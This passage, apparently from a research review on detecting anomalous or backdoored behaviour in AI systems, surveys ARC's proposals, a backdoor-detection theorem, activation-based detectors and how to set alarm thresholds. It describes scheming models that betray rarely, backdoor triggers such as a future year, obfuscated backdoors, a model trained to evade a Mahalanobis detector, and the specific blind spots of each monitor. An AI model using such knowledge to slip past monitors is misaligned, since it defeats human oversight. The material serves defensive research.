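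He thinks this is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he has doubts. The number of subsets grows exponentially (a plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion), although he expects an efficient search could overcome this. The test may also fail if the system hires people or builds another AI system to do the tampering. Removing part of that plan probably prevents the tampering entirely, so the sensors still agree.

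One could instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest plan's success depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether deleting such a fact would make the predicted picture inconsistent. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal.

The two-sensor idea can raise a false alarm when a robber also tries to tamper with the cameras. An honest system would defend every camera, but if half of its defences were deleted, the robber would take over the undefended cameras and they would disagree with the rest, so the honest plan would look like tampering. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. Christiano had already put the idea mostly on hold until ARC knows more about how its explanations would work.

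The idea is also of limited use against irreversible failures. Matolcsi notes that a system that can steal the diamond permanently has no need to fake the camera images afterwards. The sensors would then correctly show the theft, but too late to prevent it. Having two sensors helps prevent the theft only if people can test the predicted readings before the system acts and the predictor is honest.

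### Letting a slow model define the anomaly

ARC often works on a simpler problem called safe distillation, which doesn't require defining what counts as a usual reason. It assumes a trusted model, T, that gets good answers slowly by reasoning at length. Developers train a faster model, U, to solve the same tasks, but U may be a schemer that answers well only during training. An anomaly is any case in which U acts differently than T would have, and the detector must flag it in about the time U takes to run.

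This definition resolves both earlier difficulties. If U rebels where T would have cooperated, the case is an anomaly, even if U acts for the same reason as always. If T would also have launched the nanobots, U's defence is normal, however strange it looks. However, the definition relies on the strong assumption that T is both trustworthy and able to do everything that people want from U.

If T takes an hour and U takes a second, running T on every case would multiply the running time by about 3,600. Running it on one case in 1,000, chosen at random, would find recurring errors quickly, but it would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a single betrayal, which isn't enough when the stakes are high. The detector therefore has to work out T's answer without running T. This may be possible in principle, because U learned to give the same answers as T and so may contain the information needed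 to predict them.

Matolcsi doesn't see how having T helps anyone find that information. As he understood it, the vague plan was to match parts of U's reasoning with parts of T's. In his example, U is a strong chess program and T is minimax, the textbook method of working through every possible continuation to the end of the game. The two would often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to steps in that enormous search. More realistic pairs seem no easier to him. U might answer at once while T writes out a long chain of reasoning, looks things up online or consults people. Explaining why they agree would then depend partly on facts about the outside world, such as what a web search tends to return.

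Matolcsi concludes that researchers would have to detect anomalies from examples with or without T. This is a judgement about what researchers are likely to find rather than a proof, and the chess case is deliberately extreme. ARC wrote in a later post that his critique predates much of what the group now considers central to its research. Still, he makes a fair case that a clear definition of an anomaly doesn't by itself provide a way to detect one.

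### A theorem about rare triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also replace the vague idea of a usual reason with something precise. They define a game between an attacker, who plants a backdoor in a function, and a defender, who tries to notice when an input triggers it:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f. The function comes from a class F of functions that answer yes or no.
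2. The trigger x\* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f\* and the trigger, and has to say which. The defender has the function's full description and can draw as many further examples of its behaviour as needed.

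The defender sees the input because earlier cryptographic work showed that it can be infeasible to detect a backdoor by examining the model alone.

Guessing wins half the time. With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and the result holds as VC(F) becomes large. VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, take functions that say yes to every number above some cut-off. They can give either answer to any single number, but none of them says yes to 3 and no to 5, so their VC dimension is 1. For a neural network, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension close to the number of parameters.

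So the defender can become nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). The defence used in the proof shows why rarity helps. The defender trains several new functions, each on a fresh sample of the suspect function's outputs, and runs them on the input in question. If most of them disagree with the suspect function, the defender declares a backdoor.

Suppose the VC dimension is a million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion. The proof then uses about 200 million examples for each new function, which is 200 times the VC dimension and enough to bring the function's average error down to 0.5%. The chance that any of these examples shows a changed answer is still at most 20%. Most of the new functions are therefore learned only from the original function's answers, and with enough of them voting, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

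If the backdoor instead changes one answer in a million, the defender can use only about 200,000 examples for each new function before changed answers become too likely. That is too few to learn a class this flexible. In the worst case, no cleverer defence would help, because the attacker can use a million inputs with unrelated answers and change one of them. The other answers then give the defender no information about the changed one.

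ARC argues that any scheming that survives training should be rare enough for the defence to work, because bad behaviour that was common compared with 1/VC(F) would appear often during training, and training would remove it. But the guarantee depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than guess. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, the defender would fail even if the attacker only saw the trigger before f was chosen.

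A scheming model's own reasoning determines when it rebels, so its trigger is not chosen at random. ARC therefore thinks the voting defence exploits a flaw in the analogy. Training new models might not help either, since the process that produced one schemer may produce others.

The game also draws the trigger from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no training input suggests that year, ε could be zero in training, but every input could be a trigger once the year arrives. The voters would have to predict the original function's answers on inputs unlike any they had learned from, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover such inputs.

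A detector that wins the game could also raise too many false alarms to be practical, because triggers make up half of the game's cases but are rare in use. In the example with one changed answer in a billion, the proof allows false alarms on up to about 1% of ordinary inputs, or ten million for every changed answer. This ratio doesn't improve for a rarer backdoor, because the permitted false-alarm rate falls only in proportion to ε. The true number could be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

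The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so computing time matters too. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they also show that none exists for Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks. In that proof the backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the input's length in bits, so even an extremely rare trigger can escape a fast defence. The attacker scrambles the circuit so thoroughly that a fast defender can do barely better than guessing. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, though trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. Christiano and colleagues suggest that knowing how a model was trained might help its developers, just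 as knowing the attacker's secret key would make the scrambled backdoor easy to detect.

In simple enough functions, a change that affects few inputs is visible in the internal computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that comes after 30 questions applies to about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one input in a million can need 30 or more questions. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs generally needs such a long path, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions. This takes no more time than running the tree once and requires no other examples.

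Thomas Read found a counterexample showing that the same idea can fail for logical formulas. It starts with a formula over 31 switches that is true when the last two are both on. Read's backdoored version gives a different answer on just one of the roughly two billion possible settings, the one in which every switch except the last is on. A detector that checks each step of the formula for unusual combinations of inputs would find nothing, even when the backdoor is active, because every step receives each possible combination on at least one in eight settings. Rewriting the formula in a simpler but equivalent form exposes the backdoor, because one part of the new formula is true on only about one in a billion settings. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence could rewrite formulas first, but they leave open whether any fast defence works for formulas in general.

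## How does a detector turn internal activity into an anomaly score?

A detector's builders must first choose which activations to record. A language model computes a separate list of activations at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations each, a 100-token prompt therefore produces about 13 million numbers, and most detectors use only a small part of them. Johnston and colleagues mostly recorded the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reads every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. It therefore records nothing from later in the answer, when the model might settle on a harmful act.

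### Distance from the trusted average

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted cases vary. The detector computes the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. A new list of activations x then gets the score

s(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

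Suppose a model has only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high together or low together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But trusted cases quite often stray towards (2, 2) and almost never towards (2, −2). With these numbers, the squared score works out as

s(x)² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

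For (2, 2) this is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.21, which gives a score of 2.05. For (2, −2) it is 15.2/0.19, or 80, which gives a score of 8.94. The second score is high because the combination of activations is unusual, even though each activation is only two standard deviations from its mean.

Researchers use several variants of this score, and they treat the two points very differently:

| Score | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
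|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.05 | 8.94 |
| Mahalanobis distance with 0.1 added to each variance | 2.00 | 6.32 |
| Mahalanobis distance ignoring correlations | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance along the main direction only | 2.05 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues add a small constant to each variance, as in the third row. Without it, the formula can't be computed when there are fewer trusted cases than activations, because the trusted cases then don't vary in some directions and Σ has no inverse. The constant also makes the detector less sensitive in the directions where normal cases vary least.

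The *Layerwise* detector ignores correlations, as in the fourth row. With 4,096 activations it then has to estimate 4,096 variances per layer instead of about 8.4 million entries of a covariance matrix, which would be hopeless with 200 calibration cases. It also scores the change from one layer to the next instead of the activations themselves. If h_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ, the change is δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ, and the layer's score is

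s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖,

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry on clean cases. Dividing by σ_ℓ means that a shift of 0.05 in an entry that normally varies by 0.01 counts as much as a shift of 10 in one that normally varies by 2. According to the paper, the clearest anomalies appear in the entries that normally vary little. The detector then standardises the layers' scores and combines them into one number, because the signs of a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2.

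If the *Layerwise* finding holds generally, the method in the last row of the table is risky. Johnston and colleagues tried a version that measures distance only along the directions in which trusted activations vary most. In the two-activation example, that version gives the strange point (2, −2) a score of 0, the lowest possible anomaly score.

A detector that uses all directions has a different weakness, which two dimensions don't show. When there are thousands of directions, ordinary variation in the others can hide a large change in one. Suppose a model has 4,096 activations that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure moves them by 6 in a single direction. On normal cases, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The failure raises that average by only 36, so the AUROC is about 0.61. A probe that had learned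 the right direction from labelled examples would reach an AUROC above 0.9999.

Real activations are far from independent, but a measurement by Johnston and colleagues is consistent with this account. For each task and layer, they divided the squared distance between the average "Alice" activations and the average "Bob" activations by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. In the invented example, the ratio is 36/4,096, or about 0.009. *MAD research update 2*, from EleutherAI, the open research group where Johnston and Belrose work, reports that Llama separated the two kinds of case less than Mistral did, although its behaviour still clearly differed for "Bob". A model's behaviour can therefore change in an important way without its activations moving far enough to show up in these scores.

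How builders rescale a score can matter too. Chen and colleagues convert distances to a scale from 0 to 1 in two ways. One version interpolates between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training distances. Everything beyond the 95th percentile must then count as 1, so a mildly unusual case can get the same score as an extreme one. The other version uses a smooth curve and keeps the distances in order.

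### Neighbours instead of an average

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted cases as a single oval cloud. If half of them are sums and half are translations, their activations may form two separate clusters, with the average in the empty space between them. A failure that lands in that space would get a lower anomaly score than any real sum or translation. Chen and colleagues also tested a Gaussian mixture model, which fits several clouds and uses −log p(x) as the score, where p(x) is the probability density of the fitted clouds at x. In another method, they trained a small network to place safe cases close to one of several centres, and scored a new case by its distance to the nearest centre. Because the network is trained only on safe cases, its training doesn't prevent it from discarding the information that would distinguish a failure.

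The local outlier factor does without clouds or centres. Johnston and colleagues stored all the trusted activations and compared each new case with its k nearest neighbours among them:

LOF(x) = (average density around the k neighbours of x) / (density around x).

The density around a point is one divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. The full definition also limits the effect of very small distances. If a new case is on average 3 units from its neighbours, and they are on average 1 unit from theirs, it scores 3. If the neighbours are also 3 units from theirs, it scores 1, because the trusted cases in that region are just as spread out.

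A failure goes unnoticed if its internal activity is close to that of trusted cases, and a few similar failures in the trusted set may be enough to cause this. With k = 20, 21 nearly identical failures in a trusted set of a million cases can make the next such failure score about 1. The same 21 cases would usually have little effect on a Mahalanobis distance, which depends on averages over the whole million.

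In practice, the two scores succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers, so if one detector fails on a task, switching to the other is unlikely to help. The correlation doesn't measure whether the detectors miss the same individual cases.

### Features that were never active before

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person could recognise, such as legal language or a date. Johnston and colleagues ran the trusted cases through such an autoencoder and recorded which features were active on any of them. The score of a new case is the number of its active features that were never active on the trusted set. For example, if the trusted cases activated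 only features 12, 40, 77 and 301, and a new case activates 12, 77, 560 and 812, its score is 2.

This score is easy to interpret, because whoever investigates the alarm can look up features 560 and 812. But it ignores how strongly features are active and how they combine. If the trusted set contains cases about deleting temporary files and others about making backups, a plan to delete the backups may activate only familiar features. The score can also be high for a harmless input, such as a question about volcanoes that activates several new features.

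The autoencoder also needs a feature for the failure. It learns its features from data, and Johnston and colleagues trained theirs on the original model, before fine-tuning taught that model the faulty rules. Anything absent from that data may have no feature of its own. One remedy would be to check how badly the autoencoder reconstructs a new case's activations, since a missing feature should leave an error. In the tests, counting new features drew much the same distinctions as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, with a correlation of 0.99 between their AUROCs.

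### Density under a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is a network that reshapes activations, in a reversible way, until they follow a simple distribution with a known formula. If f is the reshaping, the density of the original activations is given by

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the simple distribution and J(x), the matrix of f's derivatives at x, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space there. Johnston and colleagues used a Laplace distribution, which for a single number z has density ½e^(−|z|). Suppose there is one activation and the flow divides it by 3. An activation of 0 has density ½ × ⅓, or about 0.167, and an activation of 6 has density ½e^(−2) × ⅓, or about 0.023. The second is about seven times less likely, so it counts as more suspicious.

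A flow can describe clusters and curved shapes that a single cloud can't. But a case can have a high density without being typical. In the invented model with 4,096 independent activations, nearly all normal cases lie about 64 units from the mean, because thousands of small deviations add up. A case at the mean has the highest density but almost never occurs. A density score and a Mahalanobis distance would both rate it the least suspicious case possible, so they could miss a failure that mainly suppresses the model's usual activity.

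Johnston and colleagues also fed the flow's outputs to a Mahalanobis detector, which did better on average than the density score. The flow learned from the original model, so the density score can flag changes from fine-tuning even when they are harmless and appear throughout the trusted set.

### What influenced the output

Every score so far treats an activation as equally important whether or not it affected the answer. Attribution features record the effect instead. Johnston and colleagues gave their models yes-or-no questions and measured m, the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". They then estimated how m would change if they replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its average value:

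effect ≈ (average value − actual value) × (slope of m with respect to that value).

Suppose a head's output is a single number, 0.8, its average is 0.2 and the slope is 1.5. The estimated effect of replacing the output with its average is (0.2 − 0.8) × 1.5 = −0.9, so the lead of "Yes" would shrink by about 0.9. If the slope were 0, the estimated effect would be 0, however active the head was. This shortcut, called attribution patching, estimates the effects of all the heads from one calculation of the slopes. Replacing each head's output in turn and rerunning the model would give exact effects but take far longer.

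For each layer, the effects form a new list of numbers, which the detector scores with a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor. In one variation, the researchers trained a probe to predict the model's answers on trusted cases and estimated how much its accuracy would fall if activity in earlier layers changed. The probe needs no examples of failure because its labels are the model's answers.

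The straight-line estimate goes wrong when components are redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Yes", removing one changes nothing, so both may appear irrelevant. The estimate also requires choosing which output to measure. The choice is obvious for a yes-or-no question, but an agent that writes a long program could do harm in any line, and a component's effect on one word may not indicate its effect on the others.

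EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat scores based on activations alone, even though attribution in principle comes closer to the reasons for an output. The two kinds of detector failed in somewhat different cases. The correlation between an attribution detector's AUROCs and those of the Mahalanobis detector was only 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did no better than chance, while the reverse was much less common. This suggests that a combination could help, but performance did not improve when Johnston and colleagues simply joined the activation and attribution lists.

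### Using the unlabelled cases

Offline scores can recover some of the information that a detector lacks when nobody has labelled a failure. The quantum entropy score first rescales all directions so that the trusted cases have a variance of 1 in each. It then measures the variance v of the unlabelled cases in every direction. A direction with a variance well above 1 may be one in which a group of failures differs from normal cases, so the detector gives it extra weight. In the method that Johnston and colleagues adapted, which comes from work on finding poisoned training data, the weight is

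exp(α(v − 1) / (v_max − 1)),

where v_max is the largest variance found. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score ranks cases just as the Mahalanobis distance does. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the single direction with the most excess variance.

This helps in the example where a failure moves 4,096 activations by 6 in one direction. If half of the unlabelled cases are failures, the variance is 1 + ¼ × 36 = 10 in that direction and 1 in the others. With α = 4, the failure's direction gets about 55 times the weight of any other, and the AUROC rises from 0.61 to above 0.99, provided there are enough cases to measure the variances accurately.

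The benefit disappears when failures are rare. With a million unlabelled cases, chance alone would make the measured variances range from about 0.88 to 1.13. The failure's direction would stand out from that noise only if failures made up more than about 0.2% of the cases.

Johnston and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian distribution to the trusted cases and another to the unlabelled ones, and scored each case by how much better the second distribution fits it than the first. In an extended version, they repeatedly reassigned cases to the two distributions and refitted both until the result stopped changing. Because they had few cases relative to the number of activations, they began the simpler version by discarding every direction in which the trusted cases did not vary. That version would miss a failure that differs from normal cases only in such a direction, even though this kind of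 failure ought to be the easiest to notice.

All these offline scores also respond to harmless differences between the trusted and unlabelled cases. If the unlabelled questions are harder or concern a new topic, this may produce the largest excess variance, and the detector will then score cases mainly by that difference.

### A second model as the reference

A detector can use another model to predict normal activations instead of describing them statistically. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a publicly available model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on a small collection of harmless text. The score for each new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations. The harmless text doesn't contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the public model learns the suspect's normal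 processing but not its response to the trigger.

Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also get high scores. This helps someone searching a model for hidden behaviour, because they don't have to guess the exact trigger. But when the model is in use, a harmless prompt may get a high score only because it resembles a dangerous one. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a model trained with this defence in mind, and found that it could not evade detection without weakening the hidden behaviour.

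The method depends on the public model lacking the behaviour. If both models acquired the same bad tendency from similar training data, they would both show it and the difference would stay small.

### The least effect that good reasons explain

The Alignment Research Center's proposal would directly score the reasons for an output. Christiano's pessimistic rule assigns a score to each new case and allows for a small share ε of bad reasons in the training data.

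In the simplest version, there are N separate reasons why the diamond may appear safe, which account for shares p₁, p₂, …, p_N of the training cases in which it does. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε. The detector then computes, for a new input x,

E(x) = the smallest share of the effect on x that any plausibly good S explains.

An anomaly score could be 1 − E(x). Suppose the diamond appears safe because no robber came (60% of cases), because the lock held (30%), because an alarm scared the robber away (9.5%), or because of a fourth mechanism that nobody understands (0.5%). With ε at 1%, a plausibly good set can omit only the fourth mechanism. If a new prediction depends entirely on the lock, every plausibly good set explains it fully, so E(x) is 1 and the score is 0. If it depends entirely on the fourth mechanism, the set that omits that mechanism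 explains none of it, so E(x) is 0 and the score is 1. If it depends 70% on the lock and 30% on the fourth mechanism, E(x) is 0.7 and the score is 0.3.

With ε at 10%, a plausibly good set could also leave out the alarm, so the detector would flag the 9.5% of cases in which the alarm worked. With ε at 0.1%, no set could leave out the fourth mechanism, so the detector would accept that mechanism as normal even if it is tampering. So ε has to be larger than the total share of the bad reasons and smaller than the share of each good one. No such value exists if any good reason is rarer than the bad ones combined.

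Christiano gives an extreme example in the Alignment Research Center post. Let ε be one in a billion, and suppose the diamond stays put for a billion equally common reasons, each a slightly different kind of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168. The other 999,999,999 types cover exactly 1 − ε of the training cases, so they form a plausibly good set. Because that set doesn't explain the new prediction, the detector flags the input. The same argument applies to every type, so the detector would flag every normal case that depends on a single reason, even though nothing about these cases is new.

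Making ε slightly smaller removes all of these false alarms, because no type of permanence can then be left out, but this is safe only if tampering is rarer still. Christiano's other remedy is to have the AI system propose a range of plans that rely on the various reasons in their usual proportions. An explanation that leaves out one type of permanence would then still cover almost all of the plans. If a system's plans all rely on tampering, an explanation that leaves out tampering would cover none of them, and the system would be flagged. Christiano considers the false alarms mild and manageable.

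The proposal must also restrict the detector to removing whole mechanisms from the explanation, as one removes terms from a sum. If the detector could exclude individual cases, it could always construct a set of reasons that covers every case except the one being tested, so every case would look suspicious.

Nobody has a working algorithm for this at the scale of a modern AI model. Real reasons don't come as a list with percentages. Matolcsi writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC had nothing close to an algorithm for learning what is anomalous from a set of examples. A researcher at ARC wrote more recently that nobody has even turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC has meanwhile studied the more basic problem of how to work out a network's average behaviour from its parameters without running it on examples.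 It has a method that does this more efficiently than sampling for simple networks with random parameters and bell-curve inputs. The goal is still to explain and detect misalignment, according to *Returning to ARC*, a post by ARC's executive director.

### How far the trusted cases account for an output

Keenan and colleagues replace the missing definition of "explain" with something a computer can measure. Their method, functional attribution, builds on influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how much a training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The influence of an example z on some quantity φ is

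IF(z, φ) = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w\*).

The trained model's parameters are w\*, and ℓ is the model's error on the example z. Each ∇ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how ℓ or φ changes as that parameter changes. The Hessian matrix H describes how the total training error curves around w\*. The influence is large if φ and the error on z depend on the same parameters in related ways.

For a model with two billion parameters, H would have about 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, and for neural networks it generally has no inverse anyway. Keenan and colleagues therefore use a newer version that replaces the formula with a covariance:

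−Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)].

Here w stands for many slightly altered copies of the model's parameters. The method produces these copies by repeatedly nudging the parameters towards lower error on one group of trusted cases, adding random noise and pulling the parameters back towards their original values. It uses a separate group of trusted cases for comparison. If the alterations that raise the error on a trusted case also raise φ, the two probably rely on shared mechanisms.

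Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into a detector. They compare a new input with trusted cases instead of training examples, because the defender may not have the training examples. Since the new input has no label, they define φ as the model's error measured against its own original answer. φ then captures how easily the alterations change that answer, whether or not it was correct.

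Some invented errors for five altered copies of a model show how the comparison works:

| Altered copy | Trusted case | New normal case | New backdoored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with the trusted case | | 1 | 0 |

The normal case's errors are higher than the trusted case's but rise and fall with them, while the backdoored case's errors do not. The detector repeats this comparison for every trusted case and averages the correlations, treating a low average as suspicious. In the language-model experiments, it used 1,000 altered copies and 313 trusted cases.

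Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because errors on anomalous cases tend to swing more widely, which can distort a plain covariance. They also tried a measure of agreement that penalises differences in size:

CCC = 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average errors on the two cases, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances and σ₁₂ their covariance. This can help, since errors on backdoored cases also tend to be higher on average, but it would give the normal case in the table only about 0.15.

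For image classifiers, averaging over all trusted cases can hide a good match, because a picture of an airplane may have little in common with pictures of frogs. Another version therefore averages within each class and keeps the highest average. The offline version also compares the new cases with each other. It subtracts each correlation from one to get a distance, draws a map that places similar cases close together, and scores each new case by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted cases.

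Keenan and colleagues also explain why backdoored cases should have low correlations. Some changes to a model's parameters greatly affect its error on trusted cases, and others hardly matter. If a backdoor relied on the sensitive directions, it would disturb the model's normal performance and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore rely mostly on the insensitive ones. For small alterations, the covariance between the errors on cases z and z′ is approximately

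∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where H now describes the error on trusted cases, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the alterations stray. If one case's slopes lie entirely in sensitive directions and the other's entirely in insensitive ones, this is zero.

Real cases overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derived a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R measures how much more the trusted cases overlap with clean cases than with anomalous ones, and A measures how much more strongly the alterations affect anomalous cases than clean ones. They checked the condition on a network that recognises handwritten digits and, with about 12,500 parameters, is small enough to compute H in full. The 208 most sensitive directions accounted for 90% of the total squared size of the clean cases' slopes, while it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for backdoored cases. R²A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly.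 The derivation uses an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and the researchers say that larger models may behave differently.

Functional attribution doesn't use activations, so it can work even when a model's activations look normal. When a language model was trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, functional attribution still separated the backdoored cases perfectly. The training did not target functional attribution, so this test doesn't show whether a model could learn to evade it too.

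The argument about insensitive directions also assumes that the failure has a separate mechanism from the model's behavior on trusted cases. This is usually true of a backdoor, because somebody added it to a model that worked without it. But a scheming model's betrayal may rely on the same mechanism as its behavior on trusted cases. Altering the parameters would then disturb both, and the correlation could stay high.

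## Where should the alarm threshold sit when failures are very rare?

Suppose an AI system takes 10 million actions a day and one action in a billion is a high-stakes failure, so a failure happens about once every 100 days. A detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of normal actions raises about 100,000 false alarms a day, or about 10 million for every failure. Because it misses one failure in ten, only about one alarm in 11 million is real.

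### The base rate

For any detector, the share of alarms that are real is

cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)),

where c is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the base rate. When failures are very rare, this is close to cπ/f. A perfect catch rate would improve the example only from one real alarm in 11 million to one in 10 million. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and for half of the alarms to be real it would have to be about one in 1.1 billion.

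People also learn little when the detector raises no alarm. The lack of an alarm lowers the chance that an action is a failure to about one in 10 billion, but that chance was already one in a billion without the detector.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that detects intrusions into computer networks. He imagined a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even software that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. One person could perhaps check that many, but only about 2% of all the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring them. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of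 people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

The anomaly detectors whose results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for the office in his example. The base rate in the AI example is 20,000 times lower than in that office, so reviewers would have to stay attentive to alarms that are nearly all false.

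If harmless activity grows but failures don't, a larger share of alarms will be false. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses this case formally. As expected false alarms increasingly outnumber expected true ones, the chance that an alarm is real falls towards zero, even if the false-alarm rate is low.

One way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of alarms people can check. If staff can review 100 a day and the system takes 10 million actions a day, the false-alarm rate must be at most one in 100,000. With one failure per billion actions, that still means about 10,000 false alarms per failure, but the reviewers can get through them. Setting this threshold doesn't require knowing the base rate, because almost every alarm is false whether failures occur once in a billion actions or once in a trillion.

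Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also recommend starting from the number of alarms a team can handle. They tested detectors on AI agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. In one set of runs, 87% failed, so about 98% of their combined detector's alarms were correct at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They calculated that, at the same catch and false-alarm rates, 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

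A stricter threshold misses more failures, and how many more depends on the detector. For example, suppose the scores of normal cases and of failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and the detector catches 90% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the threshold is tightened until the false-alarm rate is one in 100,000, the same detector catches only about 26% of failures.

### The cost of a missed failure

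The threshold should also depend on how much harm a failure would do. Let K be the cost of reviewing a normal case, and let H be the harm that reviewing a failure would prevent, minus the cost of that review. The likelihood ratio L of a score is the probability that a failure gets that score divided by the probability that a normal case does. For example, if 2% of failures and 0.01% of normal cases get a certain score, its L is 200.

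Before anyone sees the score, the odds of failure are π/(1 − π), and the score multiplies them by L. A review is worth its cost when

L × π/(1 − π) × H > K,

so the detector should raise an alarm when

L > (K/H) × (1 − π)/π.

If a review costs $10 and a failure would do $1 billion of harm, K/H is one in 100 million. With (1 − π)/π at about a billion, L has to exceed about 10. A case at that threshold has only a one in 100 million chance of being a failure, but that chance of averting $1 billion of harm is worth the $10 review. If the failure would do only $1 million of harm, L has to exceed about 10,000. The threshold falls as the harm grows and rises as failures become rarer, so a failure that is ten times rarer and ten times more harmful has almost exactly the same threshold.

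The bell-curve model shows what these thresholds would mean in practice:

| Basis for the threshold | L at the threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule, $1 billion of harm | 10 | 0.73% | 73,000 | 88% |
| 100 reviews a day | 7,200 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 26% |
| Cost rule, $1 million of harm | 10,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 66 | 23% |

A team that can review 100 alarms a day can do all the reviews that the million-dollar failure justifies, but far fewer than the billion-dollar one warrants. If the team keeps to 100 a day, it treats a billion-dollar failure like one that would cost about $1.4 million.

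In this model, hiring more reviewers would be worth the cost. Checking 73,000 alarms a day costs $73 million per failure and raises the catch rate from 26% to 88%, which averts about $620 million more harm on average. But the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every real failure they check. A person who checks 48 alarms a day would work for nearly 700 years, on average, before seeing a real failure. If reviewers recognised only one failure in ten, H would be a tenth as large and L would have to exceed 100 instead of 10.

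The cost rule has other limits for catastrophic failures. With $10 billion at stake, the required L falls to 1, so a review is worth $10 even if the score provides no evidence of failure. At higher stakes, the rule justifies reviewing even cases whose scores suggest they are safer than average. If the harm is treated as unlimited, the rule justifies reviewing everything, so review capacity has to determine the threshold.

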